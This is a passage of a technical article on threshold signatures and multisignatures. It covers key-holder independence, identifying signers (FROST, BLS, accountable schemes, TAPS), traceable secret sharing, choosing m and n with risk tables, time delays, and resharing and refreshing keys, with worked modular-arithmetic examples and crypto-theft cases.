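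The answers also have to be considered together, because an attacker can combine routes. Suppose a group uses a 4-of-7 rule. Ann and Ben work for the same company, Cara and Dan keep their keys with the same cloud provider, and the keyholders have no other connections. If we count only shared employers, an attacker has to compromise three parties, and the number is the same if we count only shared cloud providers. But an attacker who breaks into both the company and the cloud provider gets four keys from two parties.

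These kinds of control differ in strength. The owner of a cloud account may be able to copy a key without anyone noticing. An employer has to persuade or threaten people who might report it. An adviser can mislead holders but cannot sign for them. Police who arrest a holder can reliably stop that person from signing, but they get a signature only if they can unlock the key or make the holder cooperate. A group that mainly fears theft should focus on hosting, software and permissions, and one that fears obstruction should look harder at employers and governments.

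The NEAR blockchain's threshold-signing network publishes a list of its operators, so outsiders can start checking who they are. Some operators run their nodes inside Intel enclaves, which are meant to prevent them from reading their own key shares. This makes it harder for operators to collude, but it also means that several of them depend on the same supplier, Intel.

Seven competent holders with nothing in common would be hard to find, since many organizations use the same few cloud providers and chipmakers. A realistic aim is for no single answer to cover enough holders to form a quorum or a blocking group, with some margin for missed connections. The group should repeat the test regularly and give every permission an expiry date. A review of who owned Ronin's validators would have found the company's four but missed its access to the fifth.

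### What the record of thefts can show

These thefts show that a threshold that looks safe can hide a single point of control, but they don't show how often this happens. People notice when money disappears from a public blockchain, while an attack that a quorum stops may never become public. If the Axie DAO had withdrawn its permission in December 2021, the attackers might have been one signature short, and Ronin would have had little reason to announce the failed attack.

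The victims also wrote much of the record. In *Kill Chain*, Howard (2026) sorted the published claims about the Harmony theft by the evidence for them. He found independent evidence for the withdrawals and the laundering of the money, but only Harmony's own account of how the attackers got in. According to Harmony, they tricked at least one developer into installing malicious software six days before the theft. Howard considered this account thin. How Harmony stored the keys is known, but the exact route from the developer's laptop to the keys remains uncertain.

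All these cases involve cryptocurrency, where an attacker can turn a stolen quorum into money within minutes and payments are hard to reverse. That attracts skilled thieves, so groups guarding something harder to sell may face fewer attacks. They may also take longer to notice one, since no money goes missing when an intruder uses a stolen quorum to read confidential files.

Howard cites a count by TRM Labs, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, of about 207 attacks on the industry in the first half of 2026, with losses of about $972 million. The count covers attacks of every kind, many of which may have had nothing to do with a quorum. To calculate a failure rate for m-of-n groups, researchers would also need to know how many groups were operating, under which rules and for how long.

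Total losses are an even poorer guide, because one theft can exceed all the others combined. Donnelly (2026) reports in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* that North Korean attackers took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, more than six times TRM's total for the first half of the year. These figures are not enough to determine how much safer a 5-of-9 rule is than a 2-of-5 rule, or whether multisignatures fail less often than threshold signatures.

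A group can get more useful evidence about its own keys by hiring testers, giving them the access that one employer, host or supplier has, and recording how many keys they can use. At Ronin, testers with access to Sky Mavis's systems might have found a way to get the fifth signature before the thieves did.

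## Can anyone tell which members of a quorum signed?

Counting independent parties shows who could form a quorum, but after a harmful approval, people also want to know which members signed. Suppose any five of a foundation's nine board members can release money from its endowment, and staff discover that a valid approval has sent $40 million to a sham company. Four members say they did not sign. The signature scheme the board chose determines whether anyone can check their claim.

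Boneh and Komlo call a threshold scheme private if its signatures reveal nothing about the threshold or the signers. They call it accountable if each signature identifies everyone who made it and no quorum can produce a signature that identifies someone else.

### Why FROST and BLS hide the signers

In FROST and threshold BLS, the signers in effect find a polynomial from m points. Micali, Ohta and Reyzin (2001), in *Accountable-Subgroup Multisignatures*, point out that the result doesn't reveal which m points the signers used. This is clearest in BLS. In the earlier 2-of-3 example, Ann, Ben and Cara hold the shares 2, 10 and 1 of the key 11, and M is the point that represents the message.

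| Signers | Combining their parts | Signature (modulo 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | 2 × 2·M − 1 × 10·M = −6·M | 11·M |
| Ann and Cara | 10 × 2·M + 8 × 1·M = 28·M | 11·M |
| Ben and Cara | 3 × 10·M − 2 × 1·M = 28·M | 11·M |

The three signatures are identical, so no amount of computing could show which pair made a given signature. FROST signatures differ each time, but only because the signers draw new random nonces. Ann and Ben's combined nonce was 13 when they made the signature (30, 6). Ann and Cara would have made the same signature if their nonces had combined to 13, which was just as likely. In *Efficient Accountable Multisignatures*, Poelstra (2015) calls such signatures "signer indistinguishable".

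The coordinator knows who took part and could keep a log. Boneh and Komlo consider this a bad way to trace signers, because a dishonest quorum could get the coordinator to leave out an entry or delete it afterwards. Saved contributions from individual signers are also weak evidence, since a quorum that pools its shares can calculate everyone else's. Ann and Ben can work out from their shares, which lie on the line 11 + 8x, that Cara's share is 1, and could then make a contribution in her name.

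Adding a list of names to the message doesn't reliably identify the signers either. Micali and colleagues give the example of a 3-of-6 group in which three members sign and list the other three. If m is more than half of n, any two quorums overlap, so at least one listed member must have signed, but nobody can tell which. On the foundation's board, the five signers could list the four members who didn't sign and one of themselves.

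### Signatures that identify their makers

The accountable alternative gives each member a separate key and makes the signers sign the list of names as well as the message. They could simply attach one ordinary signature each. Micali and colleagues showed how to compress these into one Schnorr-type signature:

1. The signers agree on the list. Each draws a nonce and sends a commitment to it to the coordinator, who multiplies the commitments together.
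2. Each signer hashes the combined commitment, the message and the list to get a challenge.
3. Each signer multiplies their private key by the challenge, adds their nonce and sends the result to the coordinator, who adds up these replies.
4. The verifier multiplies the public keys of the listed members and checks the signature against the product.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara now have separate private keys, 3, 5 and 6. Their public keys, again powers of 8 modulo 103, are 100, 14 and 9. Ann and Ben draw the nonces 4 and 7, and their commitments multiply to 23. If the challenge is 4, their replies are 16 and 10, which add up to 9 modulo 17. Their public keys multiply to 61, and the verifier accepts the signature because 8⁹ and 23 × 61⁴ are both 76 modulo 103. If they had listed Cara instead of Ben, the public keys would have multiplied to 76. Even with the same challenge, the verifier would then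 have rejected the signature, because 23 × 76⁴ is 30 modulo 103.

The signature is as long as one person's, plus a list of who signed, which takes only nine bits for a nine-member board. Any subgroup can sign, and the verifier decides whether that subgroup is enough. The verifier can count the signers or apply another rule, such as requiring either the chief executive or three senior vice-presidents.

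Multiplying public keys leaves a group open to attack when members first publish them. If Ben waits until Ann has published 100, he can publish 14 divided by 100 as his own key. The product is then 14. Ben knows that its private key is 5, so he can sign for both of them. Micali and colleagues prevent this by making members prove that they know their own private keys. *Pairing-based Accountable Subgroup Multi-signatures with Verifiable Group Setup* (Ağırtaş and Yayla, 2022) describes a similar attack on a newer scheme when the group omits such a proof.

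Signing the list also prevents members from hiding their support for an action. Suppose members send their signatures to a clerk, who submits as many as the rule requires. A member who wants the action to go ahead but doesn't want to be blamed for it can ask the clerk to use her signature only if necessary. Micali and colleagues call such a clerk a "guardian angel". If everyone signs the full list, each signer knows in advance who shares responsibility. But the group has to start again if a listed member drops out. Bitcoin scripts and Safe wallets count signatures that don't cover such a list, so their records don't show whether other members also signed.

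*Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures*, by Boneh, Partap and Rotem, presents the first accountable schemes whose members can renew their key shares without changing the group's public key, as was already possible in private schemes.

### Revealing the signers only to a tracer

Boneh and Komlo's hybrid, called TAPS (threshold, accountable and private signature), hides the signers from the public but lets a tracer identify them with a secret tracing key. It also adds a combiner, who assembles each signature.

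Their general method can start from any accountable scheme. During setup, the group creates the members' keys as usual but doesn't publish the accountable scheme's public key, which could reveal the threshold. It publishes a commitment to that key instead, along with an encryption key for the tracer and a signature-checking key for the combiner. Approving a message then takes four steps:

1. A quorum makes an ordinary accountable signature on the message and the combiner receives it.
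2. The combiner encrypts this signature so that only the tracer can read it, padding it to a fixed length so that its size doesn't reveal the number of signers.
3. The combiner makes a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted contents are a valid accountable signature on this message, under the key the group committed to.
4. The combiner signs the message, the encrypted contents and the proof.

The finished TAPS signature consists of the encrypted contents, the proof and the combiner's signature. Anyone can check the proof and the combiner's signature. To trace the signature, the tracer checks the combiner's signature, then decrypts the contents to identify the signers.

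The proof makes this better than a log, because even a quorum that conspires with the combiner can't make a valid signature without enclosing its members' identities. The combiner's signature protects privacy. Without it, an attacker could submit altered ciphertexts for tracing and learn something from the answers.

Boneh and Komlo call the general method inefficient because the combiner has to prove a complicated statement. They give two faster versions based on Schnorr signatures. By their formula, the simpler one needs 36 numbers or curve points for a nine-member board. If each takes 32 bytes, the total with the combiner's signature is about 1.2 kilobytes, or about 19 times the size of a FROST signature. Ordinary Schnorr software also can't check a TAPS signature, so the board would need a gate or blockchain that supports it.

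### How far to trust the combiner and the tracer

A dishonest combiner or tracer can expose the signers, but neither can forge an approval or frame an innocent member. Boneh and Komlo's security definition requires forgery and framing to be infeasible even for an attacker who holds both the combiner's and the tracer's secret keys.

The greater risk for the foundation is losing the ability to trace. If someone destroys the tracing key, TAPS becomes an ordinary private scheme. Micali and colleagues had already raised this objection to group signatures, an older technique in which one member signs anonymously and a manager can identify the signer. They noted that someone who wants to avoid accountability can "eliminate" the manager, for example by destroying the manager's computer.

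The group can divide the tracing key by secret sharing, as Boneh and Komlo suggest. The foundation might give shares to its auditor, its regulator and an outside law firm under a 2-of-3 rule. None of them could then identify signers alone, and losing one share wouldn't prevent an investigation.

*Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) spreads the combining and tracing roles across the computers of a blockchain run by approved organizations. Both tasks take place inside enclaves, so the operators don't see the signers' identities, and a group of notaries must approve each trace. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability via Secretly Designated Witnesses* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) keeps one combiner and one tracer but requires secret witnesses to help with each trace. In the paper's tests, tracing an approval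 with five witnesses took 370 milliseconds.

Both designs restrain a tracer who wants to pry, but both let the signers choose the notaries or witnesses. Five dishonest board members could pick people who would refuse to help the tracer, even from an approved list. An organization that mainly fears its own signers should appoint the notaries or witnesses independently, before anyone signs.

### What could the foundation's investigator establish?

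The table assumes that exactly five members' keys produced the approval and that the schemes work as designed.

| Scheme | What the approval reveals | Can the other four clear themselves? |
|---|---|---|
| FROST or threshold BLS | A quorum's shares made it | No |
| The same, with a list of five names | At least one listed member's share helped make it | No |
| Separate signatures | Which five keys signed | Partly, since they may also have signed without anyone submitting their signatures |
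| Accountable-subgroup multisignature | Which five keys signed, and that each signed the full list | Yes, for this approval |
| TAPS | Nothing about the signers to the public, but all five keys to the tracer | Yes, if the tracer cooperates |

A FROST or BLS signature could have come from any of 126 groups of five, and each member belongs to 70 of them, so it implicates all nine equally. If all nine deny signing, at least five are lying, unless someone stole or misused their keys. The innocent members could offer travel records or logs from their signing devices, but travel records don't show whether a key was used, and the logs are only as reliable as the devices. The five guilty members could also tell the same false story and outnumber the four who contradict them.

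With TAPS, the four innocent members can't clear themselves even by handing over all their signing keys. They need the tracer to decrypt the accountable signature and give it to the investigator to check. A hostile tracer could refuse to do this, but could not falsely implicate an innocent member.

Accountable schemes identify only the keys that signed, so the five named members may say that someone stole their keys or deceived them, as thieves deceived Bybit's signers. The investigator would still know which five devices to examine first.

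### Members who sell their shares

A member can also betray the group without signing anything, by selling a key share. *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications*, by Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, describes a hypothetical collector who advertises $100 for each share of a secret stored on several servers. The collector asks for the shares in a disguised form. Even if the secret's owner finds them, she can't prove in court who sold them, so a server's operator has little reason to refuse.

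Traceable secret sharing aims to make such a sale risky. It should let the owner identify a seller and produce evidence that a judge can check, without letting the owner frame an honest holder. Shamir's scheme in its usual form doesn't prevent framing, because the dealer knows every share and could leak one to incriminate its holder.

Boneh, Partap and Rotem, in *Traceable Secret Sharing*, found a practical way to trace shares in Shamir's scheme. They assume that people who sell their shares hide them inside a program, which outputs the secret when a buyer enters enough additional shares. An investigator who obtains the program can enter made-up shares to work out whose shares it contains.

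Suppose the secret is 11 under a 2-of-3 rule, and the shares lie on the line 11 + 8x, modulo 17. The dealer gives the holders random numbers instead of 1, 2 and 3. Ben's number is 7, so his share is 16, and he sells a program containing both. The investigator enters the number 2 with a made-up share of 0, and the program returns 14. With a share of 1, it returns 12. The difference, −2, must be the Lagrange coefficient of the made-up share. If the hidden number is x, that coefficient is x / (x − 2), which equals −2 modulo 17 only when x = 7, so the program contains Ben's share.

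If the program contains several shares, repeating the test with different numbers gives points on a polynomial whose roots are the hidden numbers. Real schemes draw these numbers from an enormous range and keep them secret from the investigator, who has only a scrambled version of each. The investigator can recognize Ben's number after extracting it but couldn't have invented it to frame him. Hoffmann's *Traceable Secret Sharing Based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem* explains that the scrambled list must also stay private, because a program containing it could recognize made-up shares and refuse to answer.

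Tracing fails if m or more holders conspire, because they can recover the secret and sell it directly, which leaves no trace of their shares. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) shows that sellers can easily build programs that defeat the guarantees of all earlier schemes, and proposes stronger schemes. *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Farràs and Guiot, 2026) proves an impossibility result for programs that can remember earlier queries. The owner also has to obtain the program, which is unlikely if the seller deals privately with one buyer. Goyal, Song and Srinivasan describe tracing as more of a deterrent than a complete protection.

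Here too, the tracer has to be trusted. *Towards Public Tracing* (Dey, Hajra and colleagues, 2026) replaces the designated tracer with a threshold of the holders, and anyone can check the result.

### Should a group name its signers?

Micali and colleagues argue that anonymity can encourage cheating. If senior officers can enrich themselves by selling company assets, and mathematics guarantees that nobody will learn who signed, more of them will do it. A member who expects to answer for a decision also has a reason to read the proposal carefully.

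Knowing who signed also helps a group recover from an attack. After the Drift theft, analysts could link the misused approvals to particular council members because each had approved separately. The threshold signatures that moved Multichain's assets could not show which servers had taken part. In Boneh and Komlo's web-server example, the company keeps the tracing key offline and uses it after a break-in to find which machines the attackers control.

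The case against naming signers is strongest when the names are public. Thieves learn whom to phish, and bribers can check that the members they paid did sign. Publishing five names out of nine also exposes the four who didn't sign. If a chief executive wants a dangerous project approved, refusing could put those four members' jobs at risk, and they may sign next time to avoid trouble. Public names can therefore make members answer to whoever has the most power over them, who may not be the person they are supposed to protect.

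For most boards, the best compromise is probably to reveal the signers to an independent overseer but not to the public or the members' employers. TAPS suits a group that must publish its signatures, for example on a blockchain.

A group that controls its own gate can do this more simply. Members can make an accountable multisignature and send it to the gate confidentially. The gate then encrypts copies for two or three outside bodies and acts only after they confirm receipt. The group must trust the gate to send the copies, but it already trusts the gate to check the quorum.

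## How many key holders should there be, and how many must sign?

Knowing who signed helps only after a bad approval. The number of key holders (n) and the number who must sign (m) largely determine how likely a bad approval is, and how likely the group is to be unable to act when it needs to.

### Calculating the two risks

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance (p) of controlling any given holder's approval through theft, deception or bribery. Suppose also that each holder has a 10% chance (q) of being unavailable when needed because of illness, a lost key or a refusal. Assume for now that what happens to one holder doesn't change the chances for the others.

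Under a 2-of-3 rule, the chance that an attacker controls Ann and Ben but not Cara is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.24%. There are three such pairs, and a further 0.0125% chance that the attacker controls all three holders, which makes 0.725% in total. For any rule, the chance that an attacker controls a quorum is

P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from m to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k holders out of n. The group cannot act if more than n − m holders are unavailable. The formula for that is the same, with q in place of p and k running from n − m + 1 to n.

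| Rule | Chance that an attacker controls a quorum | Chance that the group cannot act |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 10% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 2.8% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.013% | 27% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 3-of-7 | 0.38% | 0.018% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.0006% | 2.6% |

Changing only m or only n lowers one risk but raises the other. Going from 3-of-5 to 3-of-7 triples the risk of theft but cuts the risk of lockout almost fiftyfold. To reduce both, a group must add holders and raise the threshold, as in going from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5. The right balance depends on how the group uses its keys. The root zone's operator uses 3-of-7 for the officers it assembles every quarter and 5-of-7 for backup shares it hopes never to need.

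The percentages depend on guessed probabilities. If p were 10% instead of 5%, the theft risk under 5-of-7 would be 29 times higher. Eyal (2021) notes in *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design* that nobody has properly measured how often people lose keys or have them stolen, and suspects that most people underestimate it. The table is therefore better for comparing rules than for predicting failures.

Better equipment also changes which rule is best. *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (2025) models the same trade-off and finds that both stronger security and easier recovery favor a higher threshold. If an owner moves from paper to a hardware wallet, each key is harder to steal, so requiring another one adds more protection against theft. If the owner engraves the backup words on a fire-resistant titanium plate, requiring another key is less likely to lock them out.

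### Why a second key can make things worse

The table treats theft and loss separately, but a thief who takes the only copy of a key causes both. Eyal therefore gives each key four possible states: safe, lost, leaked (both the owner and the attacker have it) or stolen (only the attacker has it). Schneier (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Access Control*, argues that this classification is also useful for accounts and other kinds of access.

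Suppose each key has a 0.5% chance of being lost, a 0.5% chance of being leaked and a 1% chance of being stolen. The arrangement fails if the owner can't use it or an attacker can. With one key, it fails 2% of the time. With two keys, it fails 3% of the time whether the rule requires both keys or either one, because a single stolen key locks the owner out under the first rule and lets the attacker in under the second. A 2-of-3 rule fails 0.1% of the time.

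Adding a fourth key may not reduce the chance of failure. Eyal searched every possible rule for small numbers of keys and found that, with four identical keys and risks like these, the best rule gives one key two votes and the others one each, and requires three votes. In this example, that rule fails exactly as often as a 2-of-3 rule that ignores the fourth key.

### One event that compromises everyone

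All these calculations assume that holders fail independently. Eyal makes the same assumption and leaves connected failures, such as two employees defecting together, to later research.

A common-cause failure is a single event that compromises every holder, such as a flaw in a device they all use. Even a 1% chance of one would exceed the independent theft risk under every multi-key rule in the table. With that risk, adding holders exposed to the same event lowers the total risk very little. Going from 3-of-5 to 5-of-9 would reduce the independent risk from 0.12% to 0.003%, but the total would only fall from 1.1% to 1.0%.

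Using several vendors can help much more. In the last column below, each vendor has its own 1% chance of a flaw that compromises all its devices. The groups of three use three vendors, the group of five uses three (supplying two, two and one devices), and the groups of seven use four (two, two, two and one).

| Rule | Theft risk if holders fail independently | With one vendor | With several vendors |
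|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.013% | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 1.1% | 0.44% |
| 3-of-7 | 0.38% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.0006% | 1.0% | 0.009% |

Under 5-of-7, vendor diversity cuts the risk more than a hundredfold. Under 3-of-7 it barely helps, because a flaw at any of three vendors gives the attacker two of the three keys needed, and more vendors mean more chances of a flaw. Diversity works best when the threshold m is well above the number of keys that any one failure can expose. At Ronin, a single company ran four validators and the threshold was five, so an attacker who compromised that company needed only one more key.

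Keys can also differ in how they fail. Eyal compares sets of three keys that each have a 10% chance of some fault. If each key is equally likely to be lost or leaked, the best rule is 2-of-3, which fails 1.45% of the time. If one of the three can leak but never be lost, the failure rate falls to 1.22% when the owner requires that key plus either of the others, because requiring a key that is always available adds no risk of lockout. A key that can be lost but never leaked should instead be enough by itself.

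### The cryptologists' election

The International Association for Cryptologic Research used a 3-of-3 rule, the most prone to lockout in the first table, and lost its 2025 election result when one trustee's key was lost. Members voted from 17 October to 16 November for three directors and four officers, according to Turner's *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*. They used Helios, an open-source web voting system that adds up the ballots while they are still encrypted, so the trustees need to decrypt only the total.

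The public election page showed that two trustees had supplied their parts of the decryption and the third, Moti Yung, had not. The association scheduled a new election for 21 November to 20 December, with the same candidates and electoral roll, and promised clearer written procedures for trustees. Yung resigned as a trustee and Michel Abdalla replaced him.

By switching to 2-of-3 to prevent another lockout, the association gave up its protection against two colluding trustees. It had some reason to worry about collusion, because nobody can make a vote secret again after trustees have read it, whereas a lockout meant only that members had to vote again. But the association votes every year. Even if each trustee had only a 1% chance of losing a key in each election, a 3-of-3 rule would have about a 26% chance of causing at least one lockout in ten elections.

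The software may have limited the choice. In *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, the hosts and Bernhard, who works on voting systems, said that Helios did not support m-of-n decryption, though they were partly guessing from its code and an old paper. Bernhard believed other programmers had made versions that did. One host pointed out that m-of-n keys are harder to set up, because the trustees need either a dealer they all trust or distributed key generation.

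IACR's *Bylaws of the International Association For Cryptologic Research* (2025), in a version prepared for approval that October, call for an election committee of at least three and a count verified by at least two independent people, but set no decryption threshold. The rules therefore allowed a better choice, such as appointing five trustees and requiring three, as a reader of Schneier's blog suggested. That would still have protected against two colluding trustees and would have allowed decryption after the loss of two keys.

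### How quickly can a quorum act?

A holder who is available this week may be asleep for the next hour, so q depends on the deadline. Suppose each holder has a 60% chance of responding within an hour. A 3-of-7 group has a 90% chance of assembling a quorum in that time, but a 5-of-7 group has only 42%. The group has to wait for its mth-fastest member, so adding holders speeds it up and raising the threshold slows it down.

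One remedy is for each holder to appoint a standing deputy with a separate key. The gate accepts either key but counts the two as one vote. If deputies are as reliable as the holders and fail independently, the 5-of-7 group's chance of a quorum within an hour rises to 91%. An attacker has two people to target for each vote, which raises the theft risk from 0.0006% to 0.016%. That seems a good trade, but the benefit shrinks if a deputy shares the holder's office, employer or holidays.

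The group can also sign approvals in advance, as the root zone's operator did during the pandemic. But whoever stores a finished approval can use it alone, so the effective threshold for that action falls to one. The holders may also have changed their minds since signing, or circumstances may have changed. The Drift thieves relied on approvals that never expired.

An approval signed in advance should name one exact action and expire soon, and the group should be able to cancel it. Signing in advance is much safer for stopping something than for starting it. If someone misuses a signed order to freeze an account, the owner can unfreeze it, but emptying the account may be impossible to undo.

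### What a time delay adds

With a time delay, the gate checks the quorum's approval, announces the pending action and waits for a fixed period before carrying it out. During that time, the holders or other designated people can cancel the action.

A delay gives the group a second chance to stop a false approval, without relying on the original signers. If watchers would catch and cancel nine out of ten false approvals, the risk that one takes effect falls by a factor of ten. This applies to common-cause failures too, so the 1% risk that more holders could not reduce would fall to 0.1%, but only if the watchers do not depend on whatever failed. If they read about pending actions on the same altered website as the signers, they will see nothing wrong.

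The delay also has to be longer than it takes people to notice a problem and respond. Ronin's staff discovered the theft after six days, so a 48-hour delay would not have helped unless someone had also been watching for large withdrawals. At Chainflip, where a team member raised the alarm after an hour, the same delay might have saved most of the money. Sending every pending action to all the key holders, including those who did not sign it, is an easy way to get people to watch for problems.

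Canceling an action should take fewer votes than approving it, since the people watching for bad actions may have little time to stop one. But if one holder can cancel any action, that holder can keep the group from acting at all. The group could let any one holder cancel an action once, and then let a larger quorum approve it again over that holder's objection.

A delay also holds up legitimate actions. A group can usually wait two days to replace an administrator, but not to repair software that attackers are already exploiting. It can reserve the delay for large or irreversible actions, or let key holders skip it by collecting more signatures.

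A threshold can also fall over time. *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* describes a "degraded multisig", in which the required number of signatures falls in stages after set periods. A wallet might need three of three keys for the first year and two of three after that, so that one lost key would not lock up the money forever. The owner has to move the money before each deadline to keep the higher threshold, and a thief with two keys may wait for the deadline to pass. The cryptologists could not have added such a rule to their decryption keys alone, because decryption does not depend on the date. They would have needed a separate mechanism to withhold an extra share until a given date.

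### Stopping and acting need different thresholds

Suppose seven people control a company's main account and can either send money or freeze all payments until they have investigated a suspicious one. A wrong payment is more serious than a wrong freeze, because the money may be lost permanently, whereas a freeze usually interrupts business for a few hours. Delay is more serious for a freeze, because the money may be gone before it takes effect, whereas a late payment is a nuisance.

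The table uses the same chances as before: 5% that an attacker controls a holder and 60% that a holder responds within an hour.

| Votes needed out of 7 | Chance that an attacker controls enough holders | Chance that too few respond within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 9.6% |
| 5 | 0.0006% | 58% |

Requiring five signatures is sensible for payments, because the company can wait a day for the fifth. A freeze that needed five signatures would probably come too late, so one or two would be better, even though false alarms would be much more likely.

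A low halting threshold makes wrongful freezes more likely. With a threshold of one, there is a 30% chance that an attacker controls someone who can freeze the account, and a disgruntled holder could also freeze it alone. Anyone who can freeze payments repeatedly can block all of them, whatever the approval threshold, and demand something in return for stopping. Frequent false alarms may also lead the other holders to lift freezes without investigating.

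The company can limit this by making freezes expire. One holder might be able to stop payments for 24 hours, at most once a month, while a longer freeze would need three votes. Freeze orders should carry individual signatures, so everyone knows who gave them. Lifting a freeze early should take as many votes as making a payment, because otherwise an attacker could cancel it.

All this assumes that halting is reversible and fairly safe. A frozen company may miss its payroll, and if the root zone's operator stopped signing for long enough, much of the internet would stop working. The group should decide in advance which functions a halt leaves running. Destroying a key or deleting data also stops a system, but it should need the higher threshold because it is irreversible.

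### Votes that are not equal

An m-of-n rule gives every holder an equal vote. In a weighted quorum, some holders have more votes, as in Shamir's example of a company whose president could sign alone. This suits groups whose members differ in responsibility or reliability, but it makes the holders with more votes better targets, because robbing one holder with three votes is often easier than robbing three holders with one vote each.

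A tiered quorum requires approval from several groups. Suppose a charity gives its trustees, its auditors and a regulator three keys each, and requires two signatures from each group. This takes six signatures, as a 6-of-9 rule would, but the trustees and auditors can't supply all six. The comparison below also gives each group a 1% chance of an event that compromises all its members, such as a break-in at the auditors' office.

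| | Any 6 of 9 | 2 from each of 3 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Can two whole groups act without the third? | Yes | No |
| Fewest holders who can block | 4 | 2, if they are in the same group |
| Chance that an attacker controls a quorum | 0.036% | 0.0005% |
| Chance that the charity cannot act | 0.83% | 8.2% |

The tiered rule makes theft about 70 times less likely but lockout ten times more likely, because each group has a veto and cannot approve if two of its members are away. Giving each group five keys and still requiring two from each would lower the lockout risk to 0.14%. The theft risk would rise to 0.003%, still below that of the 6-of-9 rule. But the charity would have to find fifteen reliable people, and the calculation still assumes that the three groups fail independently.

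Tiers are easy to enforce with multisignatures, because the gate can sort the signatures by group before counting them. An ordinary threshold signature can't enforce them, since any six shares would work. To enforce tiers for a stored secret, the charity can first divide it into three pieces that are all needed to recover it. If the secret is 11, for example, the pieces might be 4, 9 and 15, which add up to 11 modulo 17. Each group gets one piece, which the charity divides among its members using Shamir's method with a 2-of-3 rule.

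## Who can change the key holders, the threshold or the rules?

The power to change an m-of-n rule is often more valuable than a key, because an ordinary approval allows one action while a rule change affects every later one. Suppose an attacker controls three holders of a company's 3-of-5 account for an afternoon. The attacker could use their approvals to make one fraudulent payment, but could also use them to remove the other two holders and lower the threshold to one, and might then control the account for years.

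### Ways to change or bypass a threshold

A quorum can usually change its own rule. In a Safe wallet, adding owners, removing them or changing the threshold takes as many signatures as making a payment. Some systems let a smaller group make these changes, which weakens the rule. If any three holders can amend a 5-of-7 rule, an attacker needs only three keys instead of five.

The owners of a Safe wallet can also install modules, which are separate contracts that act through the wallet without the owners' signatures. A module might only pay out a small monthly allowance, but someone who controls a module with broader powers can empty the wallet alone, even though the wallet's owners and threshold look unchanged.

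Replacing the program that enforces the rule has a similar effect. Bybit's attackers needed three signatures to install their own program, and after that they needed no signatures at all. Many contracts have an upgrade key that can replace the program, and whoever holds it can overrule the quorum.

Outside blockchains, the equivalent power often belongs to an administrator who replaces lost smart cards or resets logins. That person may be able to issue themselves a full quorum of credentials. PTI's staff have a comparable power over the root key, since they are allowed to drill open the officers' boxes in an emergency. A group should therefore count the parties needed to change or bypass its rule, as well as those needed to meet it.

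### Handing a divided key to new holders

With a threshold signature, the gate has no list of members to edit, so the holders change the membership by resharing the key. Ann, Ben and Cara hold the shares 2, 10 and 1 of the key 11 under their 2-of-3 rule. Suppose the group wants to replace Cara with Dan and Eve and move to a 3-of-4 rule. Any two of the old holders can do this. If Ann and Ben do it, the steps are:

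1. Each treats their own share as a secret and divides it among the four new holders, using a polynomial that suits the new threshold. Ann draws 2 + 3x + x² and Ben draws 10 + 5x + 6x².
2. They send each new holder one piece of each share and keep their own pieces.
3. Each new holder multiplies the two pieces by Ann's and Ben's Lagrange coefficients, 2 and −1, and adds the results.
4. The old holders delete their old shares.

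| New holder (x) | Piece from Ann | Piece from Ben | New share (modulo 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (1) | 6 | 4 | 2 × 6 − 4 = 8 |
| Ben (2) | 12 | 10 | 2 × 12 − 10 = 14 |
| Dan (3) | 3 | 11 | 2 × 3 − 11 = 12 |
| Eve (4) | 13 | 7 | 2 × 13 − 7 = 2 |

Any three of the new shares give the same key. For Ann, Ben and Dan, the sum is 3 × 8 − 3 × 14 + 12 = −6, which is 11 modulo 17. Nobody has rebuilt the key. Feldman's commitments let the new holders check that Ann and Ben divided their real shares.

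The old holders must keep their shares until enough new holders have received theirs, or the key is lost. *Towards Threshold Key Exchange Protocols* (2021) describes a protocol in which the new holders confirm that they are ready before the old ones send them anything.

The public key is still 23, so the gate needs no update but also can't detect the change. Any quorum could use the same steps to hand the key to strangers or lower the threshold, possibly without the other holders finding out. With a multisignature, someone has to change the gate's own list, where others can see it.

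### Refreshing shares against slow theft

A refresh gives the existing holders new shares under the same threshold. This protects against the attacker *PROPYLA* (2017) describes, who breaks into one holder after another over time.

*Pivot* (2026) uses a method in which the members divide the number zero among themselves and add the results to their existing shares. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara do this under their original 2-of-3 rule, and their polynomials add up to 4x. Ann adds 4 to her share, Ben adds 8 and Cara adds 12, so their shares become 6, 1 and 13. The key is still 11. A thief who copied Ann's share before the refresh and Ben's after it would calculate 2 × 2 − 1 = 3 instead of the key.

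The refresh has to come before the thief has m shares of the same generation. Chainflip regularly replaced its whole key, but its attacker was faster. *Pivot* also assumes that members securely erase their old shares.

### Shares that former holders keep

The weak point of both procedures is that they rely on members to erase their old shares. Blockchain Commons' *Refreshing FROST Shares* warns that a refresh does not revoke earlier shares, which stay valid for as long as the public key does. In the handover above, Cara still has her old share, 1. If Ben kept his, 10, they can recover the key by calculating 3 × 10 − 2 × 1 = 28, which is 11 modulo 17. Ben and Cara could then sign alone, even though Cara has left the group and it now requires three signers.

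With a low threshold, former members may not need an accomplice. Suppose four members of a 3-of-7 group expel the other three by resharing the key among themselves. The expelled members still have three old shares, which are enough to sign. Under a 5-of-7 rule, they would also need two current members who had kept their old shares. But once five of the original seven have left, those five could sign without help if they had all kept their old shares.

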